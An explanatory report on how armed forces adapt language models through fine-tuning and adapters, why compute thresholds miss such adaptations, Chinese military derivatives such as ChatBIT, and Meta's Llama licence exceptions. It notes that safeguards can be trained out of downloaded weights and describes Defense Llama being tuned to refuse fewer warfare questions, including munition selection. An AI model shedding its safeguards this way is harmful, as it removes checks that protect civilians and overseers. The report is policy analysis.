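# How armed forces adapt existing AI models with little computing power, and why compute thresholds miss it

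## What does it mean to adapt an existing AI model for military use?

Armed forces and defence researchers who want a language model for their own work, such as answering questions about doctrine or condensing reports, seldom train one from scratch. They start from a foundation model, a large AI model that a company has trained on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks, and fit it to military vocabulary, documents and computer networks. This takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in the original training. Some lawmakers use the amount of training computing to decide which AI models need oversight, so they can easily miss a model adapted this way.

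*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes how the US Army came to adapt existing models. In 2022, analysts at its Research and Analysis Center were supporting Project Convergence, a large experiment that tests whether technologies still in development work together. They ran T0, a small, publicly downloadable model, on classified networks to summarise documents and sort them by topic. T0 often did well but struggled with Army jargon and technical descriptions of equipment. The center could not realistically switch to a commercial model, because the network was classified and few such products existed yet, and training a new model would have cost far too much. So it trained existing models further on Army text and called the results TRACLM.

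### Pretraining and weights

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed series of calculations that uses them to predict how a text continues. The weights start out random, and pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, gives them useful values. Developers feed the model trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three-quarters of an English word. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then adjusts each weight slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. After many repetitions, the weights encode grammar, many facts and some ability to reason.

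The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A newly pretrained model is good at continuing a text but does not reliably follow instructions, so companies usually train it further into an assistant. Either version can serve as the base model, the existing model from which an adaptation starts.

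After training, a model's weights are stored as a file. For GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2020, that file is about 350 gigabytes. Anyone with the file and enough chips to load it can run and modify the model without repeating the pretraining.

Whether a model is open-weight or closed matters a great deal when adapting it for military use. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or DeepSeek's R1, whatever the licence allows them to do afterwards. People often call these models "open source", although most of their developers don't release the training data and code, and Meta attaches conditions to the use of Llama. The weights of a closed model stay with the developer or on servers the developer approves. Users reach the model through an app or an API, which lets their own software send requests and receive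 answers.

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot reliably monitor its use, cut off a customer or send a correction to everyone at once, as the developer of a closed model can. Hosting sites can take the model down, which stops casual users, but copies already downloaded remain. Anyone with a copy can also train away the model's safeguards, including its refusals to help with certain requests.

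### Ways to adapt a model

The lightest way to adapt a model is prompting, which means writing instructions and background into the request itself. Prompting does not change the model's weights and needs no more access than any customer has. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, tried it with Microsoft Copilot, a commercial assistant with no special military training. Copilot summarised a handbook and a mission report well, changing length and format on request while keeping the essential points. Its suggestions for possible military uses were less consistent, and differed when they repeated the same conversation on another day. Their main worry about building military tools on commercial cloud services was whether forces could count on access and keep their operations secret.

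Retrieval automates part of writing the prompt. Software splits a collection of documents into passages and indexes them. When a user asks a question, a search program finds the passages that match it best, by shared words, similar meaning or both, and adds them to the prompt for the model to use in its answer. Retrieval suits facts that change, because replacing a document updates the system, and it works with both closed and open-weight models. But it doesn't change the model's weights, so a model that handles Army abbreviations badly in a question may also handle them badly in a retrieved passage.

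The other methods change the model's weights, and a recent defence project used them in sequence. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026), a project of two South Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems, started with a pretrained Qwen model of about 8 billion parameters and trained it in several stages on public American military material.

They began with continued pretraining, which trains a model to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but on raw text from one field. They gathered 8,119 US defence publications, converted them to plain text, and removed duplicates and the weakest passages, which left about 107 million tokens. They then added about 10 million tokens of ordinary web text, a common precaution against a model losing its general abilities as it specialises, and trained on the mixture for one pass. This stage teaches a model the vocabulary and concepts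 of a field but not how to hold a conversation, and it normally requires access to the model's weights.

Fine-tuning, in the broad sense, is any further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. One kind, called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning, uses pairs of requests and good replies, and makes such replies more probable when the model receives similar requests. Few armies have hundreds of thousands of these pairs, so researchers have language models write them. Park and colleagues took passages from doctrine and from ten years of defence news and had a model generate questions about each one. The model then answered the questions using that passage and supporting passages found by retrieval, which produced 255,000 pairs. They first trained on these pairs mixed with 939,000 general examples, then trained again with only 100,000 general ones, so that the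 emphasis moved gradually towards defence.

The Army's experience suggests that the content of the pairs matters. For the second version of TRACLM, Ruiz and Sell continued pretraining a model on Army documents, then trained it on about 52,000 general-purpose pairs. The model had learned the material and followed instructions but handled follow-up questions poorly. Ruiz and Sell suspected this was because there were too few pairs and none were about the Army. For the third version, they converted the Army documents into roughly 500,000 pairs, added 300,000 general-purpose ones and trained in a single stage. They also switched to a newer base model, so comparing the two versions doesn't show how much the new pairs contributed.

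Some developers of closed models, including OpenAI, let customers fine-tune them without having the weights. The customer uploads examples through an API, the company runs the training, and the altered model stays on the company's servers. An army that fine-tunes a model this way has to give the company its examples. Ruiz and Sell argue that models the Army hosts and controls itself cost less to operate and reduce the risk of classified material leaking into commercial systems.

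Preference training usually comes last. It trains the model on pairs of answers to the same question, with the better answer marked. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's judgements supply a reward that steers the model. Direct preference optimisation, a simpler method that Park and colleagues used, adjusts the weights directly from the pairs. It makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one and limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. For 19,000 defence questions, they used their existing answers as the better ones and had another model write fluent but flawed alternatives. Some of these were incomplete or too sweeping, for example, and others confused two related military terms. They mixed these pairs with 273,000 general ones, because general preferences alone might have diluted what the model had learned about defence.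 Preference training needs the same access as fine-tuning, either the weights or a company willing to run the job.

Low-rank adapters are a cheaper way of carrying out any of this further training. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing the original weights and training a small add-on beside them. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning may alter every entry of a matrix W. The adapter leaves W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes

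Wx + BAx

for an input x. The width of B and the height of A is the rank, r, and it can be very small. In GPT-3 a square matrix with 12,288 rows holds about 151 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 4 for the same matrix holds about 98,000. B starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as before, and training moves only A and B.

On GPT-3, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file that stores an adaptation from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. In tests by Hu and colleagues, quality matched or exceeded that of ordinary fine-tuning. A later refinement, QLoRA, also stores the frozen weights at lower precision, which makes it possible to tune models with 70 billion parameters on consumer-grade graphics chips. However, someone must have the full base model to train or run the add-on.

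### Counting the computing

The usual unit for the computing in a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in the run. Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, but that measures the speed of the hardware.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the estimate that most people now use:

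training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards from the error to find how the weights should change takes about four more. The formula fits dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token, and it leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text. "Training tokens" means tokens processed, so three passes through the same documents count three times. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the formula as one accepted way for companies to estimate their training compute, and allow an error of 30% either way.

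Take a model with 13 billion parameters that its developer pretrained on one trillion tokens. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, described exactly such a model from Meta, and a Llama model of this size was also the starting point for ChatBIT, a tool by researchers linked to the Chinese military. Pretraining took

6 × (13 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) ≈ 8 × 10^22 FLOP.

An estimate from the hardware records gives nearly the same total. Touvron and colleagues report using 135,168 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. In one of its examples, the European Commission assumes that this type of chip has a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and achieves half of that in practice. Under those assumptions, the total is about 7 × 10^22 operations.

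Now suppose that an army tunes this model on 50 million tokens, somewhat less than the 80 million or so in the Army documents behind TRACLM, and goes through them once:

6 × (13 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^6) ≈ 4 × 10^18 FLOP.

The model is the same size in both calculations, so the ratio of pretraining compute to fine-tuning compute equals the ratio of tokens, 20,000 to 1. At the efficiency of Meta's run, the fine-tuning would take one chip about seven hours, or eight chips less than an hour. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put fine-tuning at usually around 1% of pretraining compute, compared with 0.005% in this example.

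Adapters would lower the figure only modestly. *LoRA Without Regret*, a Hugging Face guide for people who train models, reports a finding from Thinking Machines Lab that adapters can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute. Of the six operations, four are in the backward pass. Two of those carry the error signal through the layers, and an adapter still needs them. The other two work out the change to each weight, which is unnecessary for frozen weights, so four of the six operations remain, or about 67%. Adapters mainly save memory, which determines how many chips a team must own or rent.

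A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, measured in FLOP, above which a law or policy places duties on a model or its developer. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. According to Heim and Koessler, regulators chose compute because it roughly tracks a model's capabilities and cost, developers can estimate it cheaply before training begins, and outsiders can check it without seeing the model's design.

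### Two routes to a military model

One way armed forces get an adapted model is to download the weights of an open-weight model and train them further on their own machines. The result is a military derivative, which is an existing model trained further for military use. The company that paid for the pretraining may never learn of it. The work requires suitable text, some chips and people who know how to run the training, and the finished model can be put on a network with no outside connection.

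Armed forces can also buy a government edition, a version of a company's closed model that only government users can get. These editions often have different refusal behavior and run on secure servers. The leading closed models are on average more capable than open-weight ones, and the company does the engineering, but the buyer depends on the company's terms and continued cooperation. The buyer may adapt the model to its work through prompts and retrieval alone, which adds no training compute.

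## What have researchers linked to the Chinese military built on open models?

The best-known military derivative of an American model is ChatBIT, which Chinese researchers described in June 2024. They built it to answer questions about open-source intelligence, which analysts draw from public material such as news sites and published documents. Within a year, Chinese military buyers were asking mostly for Chinese base models, especially DeepSeek's, and by 2026 their purchase notices also named Alibaba's Qwen and several others. Papers, patents and purchase notices document this work in some detail, but there is very little evidence of what troops use.

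### ChatBIT

Six researchers developed ChatBIT. Three worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one at Minzu University of China, and the other two at separate institutes of the Academy of Military Sciences, the leading research body of China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) explained in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* that existing language models produced fluent but false statements (hallucinations) too often for analysts to use them directly on military material. To reduce these errors, they collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-13B on them.

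They then compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general-purpose chatbot that other researchers had made from the same LLaMA-13B. ChatBIT scored higher on all four measures, by 2.4 points on BLEU, 3.2 on ROUGE-1, 2.3 on ROUGE-2 and 1.6 on ROUGE-L. Each measures how closely an answer's wording matches that of a reference answer. ROUGE-1 counts shared words and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, and BLEU combines matches of several lengths.

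Since both models started from the same weights, the difference must come from their further training. But the test does little to support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that ChatBIT provides more accurate and reliable information, because a correct answer worded differently from the reference answer can score lower than a false one with similar wording. Training on military dialogues would probably make a model's wording more like that of military reference answers even if the model learned few new facts.

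Cheung (2024) relays two examples from the ChatBIT paper in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. Asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna gave a wrong answer. Asked about a concept used in evaluating weapons, ChatBIT gave a detailed explanation and Vicuna a superficial one. These two examples, which the developers picked, don't show how often ChatBIT answers such questions correctly.

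Some press accounts of ChatBIT misidentify its base model. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), the Reuters story that made ChatBIT widely known, named the model as Llama 2 13B and dated its release to February 2023. Meta released the original LLaMA that month and Llama 2 in July. GZERO Media's *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* has the same error. A copy of the Reuters text at TechWorldBD instead has "earlier Llama 13B", which matches the researchers' abstract. The original model is weaker than Llama 2, and Meta trained it on half as many tokens.

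The other mistake is to credit ChatBIT with 90% of the ability of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, so the figure describes the models it beat. Cheung applies the figure to Vicuna, and says only that Vicuna's makers allegedly achieved it. Beating Vicuna on the word-overlap test of military questions does not show that ChatBIT has more than 90% of GPT-4's ability, because the 90% figure did not come from that test.

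Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities or how much computing power its developers used. The developers did not say whether anyone had put it into service. They wrote that they would explore using it for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions, which suggests that these uses were still plans in June 2024. China's defence ministry, the institutions and the researchers did not answer Reuters' questions.

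Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy, which then prohibited military applications. But Meta had few ways to enforce the policy, because anyone could download the weights. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, also doubted that ChatBIT's 100,000 training records added much, calling them "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. She was comparing fine-tuning data with pretraining data, and 100,000 records is an ordinary amount for fine-tuning, more than the US Army used for the second version of TRACLM. Her doubt is still reasonable, given ChatBIT's small margins over Vicuna.

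### Other projects built on Llama

Cheung found several more Chinese projects that used Llama. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned aircraft maker, used Llama 2 in simulated air combat to help an aircraft jam enemy radar. They paired it with reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to maximise a reward score. Llama 2 chose the overall jamming parameters, and the agents adjusted tactics from moment to moment as the opponent manoeuvred. The combination raised the reward score by about 25–31%, but the researchers set the scoring rules themselves, and the score doesn't measure how much better a real aircraft would survive.

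Researchers at Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer, explored using Llama 2 to control computer-generated forces, the simulated troops and vehicles that armies use in training exercises. The model would take the terrain, the enemy's movements and the mission as input and produce varied scripts for each simulated unit. More varied opponents could make exercises more realistic, but Cheung reports no measured improvement in training.

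The policing work seems to be at a similar stage. Researchers proposed using Llama to extract information from police reports, summarise incidents and sort them by type, and cited Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province, as a place where such techniques were being studied. Cheung calls the policing and electronic warfare models "deployed" in a heading, but the text beneath it describes studies and a simulation.

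Chinese researchers also found Llama flawed as a base model because its training data contained little specialised military text and too little Chinese for it to capture the nuances of the language. Fine-tuning can fix some of this, but a model pretrained on far more Chinese has an advantage.

### The move to Chinese base models

*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report for the security company Recorded Future, examined how the PLA was applying generative AI to intelligence work. Patent applications from 2024 show Chinese institutions drawing on both American and Chinese models. The table lists six of these applications. ChatGLM comes from the Chinese company Zhipu and Tsinghua University, and BLOOM from BigScience, an international research project.

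| Filed | Applicant | Purpose | Models named |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Academy of Military Sciences, War Research Institute | Turn online text into datasets of political and economic events | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| September 2024 | Academy of Military Sciences, Systems Engineering Institute | Summarise open-source intelligence | GPT-4, Llama, Claude, ChatGLM, Qwen-VL and others |
| September 2024 | DataExa, a defence contractor | Fine-tune a military model to make fewer false statements | Qwen |
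| October 2024 | National University of Defense Technology | Process satellite images | Llama 2 7B, Code Llama 7B |
| October 2024 | Ordnance Science and Research Academy, part of Norinco | Support every stage of intelligence work | ChatGLM |
| December 2024 | Academy of Military Sciences, Military Science Information Research Center | Write Chinese news briefs from English websites | Llama, BLOOM, ChatGLM, Qwen, Baichuan |

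Geng Guotong, one of ChatBIT's developers, is also an inventor on the December patent application. Six months after the ChatBIT paper, Geng's team listed Llama as one of five options, three of them Chinese.

The Norinco academy described its method most fully. It would gather intelligence from public sources, human agents, intercepted signals, maps and satellite images, and technical studies of weapons, and organise it into nine datasets. It would then derive two more datasets from these. The first would contain instructions and expected answers for fine-tuning the model, which military specialists would check and supplement. The system would update the second with the latest intelligence and use it to help build the model's inputs, much as in retrieval. The fine-tuning would be parameter-efficient, a family of methods that includes low-rank adapters. The hard part would be collecting and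 cleaning secret material from five sources, and a patent application does not show that anyone has done this.

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and its R1 model, which reasons through a problem before answering, in January 2025. The first PLA purchasing records to mention the company date from February. By late May, Haver had found over 150 references to DeepSeek in the records of the PLA and China's defence industry, significantly more than to ChatGLM or Qwen. The count includes repeated references to the same documents, so the number of purchases is lower.

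Two other reviews found the same preference for DeepSeek. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) identified dozens of notices over six months that explicitly asked for tools based on DeepSeek models, a small number for a procurement site that posts around 25,000 notices a day. In a Reuters investigation that The Jerusalem Post carried in October 2025, reporters had seen a dozen PLA tenders that year indicating the use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen.

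PLA researchers said they chose DeepSeek because it needs less computing power and runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, which matters to a military that has trouble buying advanced American ones. Chinese officials also speak of "algorithmic sovereignty", or reducing dependence on Western technology. DeepSeek fits that policy because it is Chinese, unlike Llama.

Buyers later began to name alternatives to DeepSeek, so their preference for it may have weakened. *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (IANS, 2026) reports on purchasing records that two committees of the US House of Representatives had collected. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for a command information system that could support work with both Qwen and DeepSeek. A project notice in May required four model families, DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax, to run on an internal military network with no internet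 connection, where staff would use them to develop software and AI agents. A buyer that lists four families probably cares more about having a good model it can run itself than about which company made it.

### From papers to fielded systems

A paper or patent shows that researchers tried or proposed something. A tender shows that a unit looked for a supplier, though the unit may cancel the purchase or find that the product disappoints. A company that exhibits a product has at least built something to display. Only a system that units use in their ordinary work changes what an army can do, and evidence of such systems is scarce.

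Most of the detail now comes from tenders. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) also draws on later records. In August 2025 one unit requested a DeepSeek system to translate, extract key information, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. In other notices, the PLA sought DeepSeek to control groups of unmanned vehicles and for propaganda and "psychological attack" systems.

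In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province wanted DeepSeek and other models built into a cyber range, a closed network on which personnel practise attack and defence. The functions it listed included "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The House committees cite a notice of 10 July for a cyber range with the same two functions, but identify no live operation in which the PLA used DeepSeek.

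Some requests are for more routine work. In October 2024 the PLA sought Zhipu's GLM models for an office network, where staff could adapt them for local use. A notice of 2 July called for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records, check their quality and assist doctors with decisions. Published notices may be unrepresentative, since the PLA presumably buys its most sensitive systems in secret. McFaul and Bresnick caution that the documents do not support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted.

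Haver found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in purchasing records, but only three likely cases of the PLA or defence industry buying or seeking it for intelligence work. The documents were too vague to confirm another fifteen. One of the three likely cases was a system for spotting early signs of infectious disease in online data. A company named Zhongke Wenge placed first in the bidding for it in December 2024.

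Cheung and Lau found that private companies won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek into PLA tools. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found a similar pattern across AI-related contracts more broadly. Nontraditional vendors, most of them founded after 2010, won 764 of these contracts, more than either of the other two groups of suppliers.

The contractor DataExa launched Tianji in 2023, calling it China's first military large model and claiming that it serves more than 70 military uses. DataExa built Tianji on a platform that includes ChatGLM, Llama and BLOOM, and its own video shows ChatGLM running the intelligence chatbot. Haver did not test the claims of companies like DataExa and warns that such companies have reason to exaggerate.

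The most prominent product on display is Norinco's P60, a military vehicle unveiled in February 2025. Reuters described it as powered by DeepSeek, and it can reportedly perform combat-support operations autonomously at 50 kilometres per hour. It is unclear what the language model does on board. Self-driving vehicles normally rely on separate vision and control software, so DeepSeek may only interpret orders or plan tasks. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in the documents it reviewed had been built.

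Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and said a conventional planning team would need 48 hours to do the same work. Reuters could not verify this. The speed is also little evidence that the assessments were good, and planners would not normally work through 10,000 scenarios.

The best public evidence of actual use comes from TRS, a Chinese data company that built a model for open-source intelligence on DeepSeek. Its 2024 annual report lists "multiple defense departments", the PLA National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology among the customers. This is the seller's own account, and two of the named customers are academies rather than combat units. A senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters said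 in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek. The police are also running pilot projects, but Cheung and Lau found that officers mostly use DeepSeek for drafting documents and other basic tasks.

PLA researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Some reported that it made unstable or high-risk tactical suggestions, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Others noted uneven response times, results that were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and tests too small to support firm conclusions.

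Some of their technical claims look doubtful too. In one paper, researchers argued that DeepSeek could run on drones because it is about one-eighth the size of GPT-4. Researchers at a PLA artillery academy thought R1 was too large for small platforms and recommended the "more compact" V3. But both models have 671 billion parameters, and their weights take up hundreds of gigabytes, far more than a small drone's computer could hold. The researchers may have been thinking of the much smaller models that DeepSeek released alongside R1.

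### Did open American weights make a difference?

Llama clearly saved some researchers work, but that is a much smaller benefit than strengthening the armed forces. The ChatBIT team could skip pretraining by starting from LLaMA-13B, and the aircraft and arms makers could run experiments that would otherwise have needed a large training budget or another suitable model. The projects Cheung describes in a 2024 analysis produced a modest gain in word overlap, a better score in a simulation and several proposals. These results are weak evidence for Cheung's conclusion that adapted versions of Llama were improving China's national defence capabilities.

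The researchers also probably did not need Llama for long. Alibaba released its first Qwen weights in August 2023, and DataExa had ChatGLM on its platform by that October, both well before the ChatBIT paper appeared. Losing access to Llama in 2023 would have left researchers with fewer choices and probably a weaker model, but losing it two years later would have made little difference.

The PLA can now find a capable base model at home. Chinese models have since become strong enough that foreign defence projects use them; the South Korean project SALUTE started from Qwen. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) counted over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, more than for any other model family. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, cited an American developer's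 finding that in September 2026 Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees also reported, with "moderate confidence", that visits to Zhipu's headquarters by people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence bureau indicated a channel between the bureau and the company.

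Some of this work still involves American weights. McFaul and Bresnick found that in May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which US export controls cover, to run "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. The laboratory almost certainly meant the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek released with R1. DeepSeek made that model by training Meta's Llama 3.3 on answers from R1, so a tender that names only Chinese models can still involve an American one. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model the same way, so a Qwen model of similar quality could probably have replaced the Llama-based one.

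Chinese military researchers also use American models whose weights they cannot download. They do this through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on the subject, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). In one case, researchers from PLA Unit 96941 considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries to do the same work inside military networks. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) adds that the researchers found no significant difference in accuracy, completeness or concision between the two models' summaries.

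Leading Chinese models may also have been built partly by distillation. A team led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences got DeepSeek-V3 to name OpenAI as its developer and Qwen-Max to name Anthropic. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model can learn such statements from chatbot transcripts on the web. Moonshot has denied US government allegations that it built Kimi K3 by distillation. Cheung considers distillation important to Chinese AI but not decisive. Cheung also notes that military papers appear one to two years after the work they describe, so the published cases mostly involve American models from 2023 and 2024.

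Open American weights plausibly helped PLA research materially for a short period, but the claim that they have helped with anything since is weak. A convincing argument would need to identify a Llama-based system in service and show that a Chinese base model could not have done the same job. None of the published cases comes close to this. American chips are harder for the PLA and its suppliers to replace than American weights. DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed hardware, and PLA units were still requesting Nvidia chips in 2025.

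## Do licence terms decide which armed forces can build on open models?

Licence terms restrict companies and governments that want to build on an open-weight model legally and publicly, but they do little to stop an army that is willing to ignore them. Researchers linked to the Chinese military built ChatBIT on Llama even though Meta prohibited military use, while American contractors needed Meta's permission to sell Llama-based tools to the Pentagon. Meta announced that permission on 4 November 2024, three days after Reuters reported on ChatBIT.

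### Meta's ban and its exceptions

Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids using the model for military purposes, warfare, nuclear industries or espionage. It also forbids any use that falls under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US export rules for weapons and related technical data. The policy makes no exception for the United States or any other government.

In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024), Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that Meta was making Llama available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to the companies supporting them. He named 14 partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril, Amazon Web Services and Scale AI. He argued that language models could help with logistics, cyber defence and tracking terrorist financing. He also expected the world to settle on one open standard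 for AI models, as much of it did with Linux and Android, and wanted that standard to be American rather than Chinese.

The announcement probably wasn't a response to the ChatBIT story. Meyer (2024) points out in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* that Meta could hardly have assembled so many partners in a couple of days. Scale AI had also been fine-tuning Llama 3 for military users well before the announcement, in what it describes as a collaboration with Meta. So Meta had apparently already agreed in private to at least one use that its public policy prohibited.

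Meta soon extended the permission to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and European Union institutions. Clegg's successor, Joel Kaplan (2025), announced the change in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* and wrote that Meta would consider further countries in consultation with the US government.

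Meta never removed the ban. Its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, for a model released five months after Clegg's announcement, repeats the ban and adds references to US laws on biological and chemical weapons. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) described an approval for uses that the policy forbids, which is more accurate than some press coverage that described the ban as over. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites government agencies and their partners to write in if the policy prohibits what they want to do, and promises to decide case by case. An allied army therefore relies on a separate permission from Meta, and neither Clegg nor Kaplan set out the legal terms of that permission.

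The Llama 4 policy also denies companies based in the European Union the rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and all the Llama 4 models Meta released are multimodal. Under the standard terms, a German arms company cannot build on them, but the German army can use a finished product that an American company built on them. Kaplan's announcement does not mention this restriction, so it is unclear whether the permission lifts it.

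### What contractors built with Llama

Most of the uses Meta named are routine. Oracle was building on Llama to combine information from aircraft maintenance documents so technicians could diagnose faults faster. Lockheed Martin added Llama to its AI Factory, an internal platform, for writing code, analysing data and improving business processes. Kaplan also mentions a pilot project with the US Army's Combined Arms Support Command that uses AI and augmented reality to speed up routine repairs. Neither executive reports any results, such as shorter repair times.

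Much more is known about Defense Llama, which Scale AI announced on the same day as Clegg's post. Scale AI prepares training data for AI developers and sells software to the Pentagon. According to Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024), the company fine-tuned Llama 3 on military doctrine, international humanitarian law, and policies chosen to match the Pentagon's guidelines for armed conflict and its ethical principles for AI. It offers the model only on Donovan, its platform for controlled government environments.

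Dan Tadross, Scale AI's head of federal delivery, said in DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) that the company built the model because commercial ones often refused questions about warfare, even from approved officials on classified networks. An officer using one in a planning exercise might be told to seek a diplomatic solution. Tadross's team used supervised fine-tuning to teach Defense Llama military material, then reinforcement learning from human feedback to adjust its tone, with examples based on the intelligence agencies' style guides.

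In a demonstration for DefenseScoop, Tadross asked Defense Llama and another commercial model which munition would destroy a hardened structure while limiting damage to a nearby civilian building. The other model refused to answer, while Defense Llama gave a long answer listing factors such as the target's hardness and distance from civilians. Defense Llama also answered a question about Iran's tactics that the other model refused. Two questions chosen by the seller can show that Defense Llama refuses less, but they provide little evidence about whether its answers are right.

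Munitions experts who spoke to The Intercept (2024) found serious mistakes in a similar example on Scale AI's website. The imaginary user asked which guided bombs of one type an F-35B could drop to destroy a reinforced concrete building with minimal collateral damage. The model suggested three, weighing 500 to 2,000 pounds. Trevor Ball, a former US Army bomb disposal technician, said the United States has no 500-pound bomb of the penetrating kind described. He added that the question ruled out the weapons that forces generally use to limit collateral damage. A human specialist would have asked about the building and its surroundings before recommending anything.

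Scale AI replied that a hypothetical example on a website does not represent the deployed model, and added a caption saying the image was for demonstration only. That is a fair point about the particular errors, but Scale AI chose the example to advertise a model it called accurate, and showed DefenseScoop much the same scenario. Scale AI's *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, a product page, mentions tests designed for the Defense Department but gives no scores, so outsiders cannot tell how accurate Defense Llama is.

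It is also unclear how widely it is used. Tadross said in 2024 that some combatant commands and other military groups had access on certain networks, but declined to name the networks or units. In February 2026 the product page still described Scale AI's custom defence models as built on Llama 3, by then almost two years old. Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025) reports that Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, in a $14 billion deal, and hired Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale AI later announced a Defense Department agreement worth up to $100 million, but that figure does not show how much of the work involves Llama.

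Meta's plans no longer centre on Llama. Its developer site still offers Llama 3 and Llama 4, but lists no later Llama and puts a newer family of models, Muse, ahead of them. Clegg and Kaplan gave permission only for Llama, so contractors cannot assume that the permission covers Muse.

### Why the ban binds a contractor but not a foreign army

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) makes the acceptable use policy part of the contract. If a user breaks the policy, Meta can end the licence, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it. The courts of California have exclusive jurisdiction over disputes.

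These terms matter to a company like Lockheed Martin because it has assets that an American court can reach, and its customers expect it to have the rights to any software it delivers. A breach could lead to a lawsuit and the loss of a contract, so its lawyers would probably stop the project before Meta heard of it. A European or South Korean arms company that does business in the United States has similar reasons for caution.

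Meta would find it much harder to enforce its licence against a Chinese military institute. It would first have to discover the use, and it acknowledges that it cannot see what people put into a downloaded model or what comes out. The ChatBIT project became public because its developers published a paper. Meta would then have to sue part of a foreign state, which can often claim immunity, and persuade a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. Even then, no outsider could check whether the institute had deleted every copy from a closed military network.

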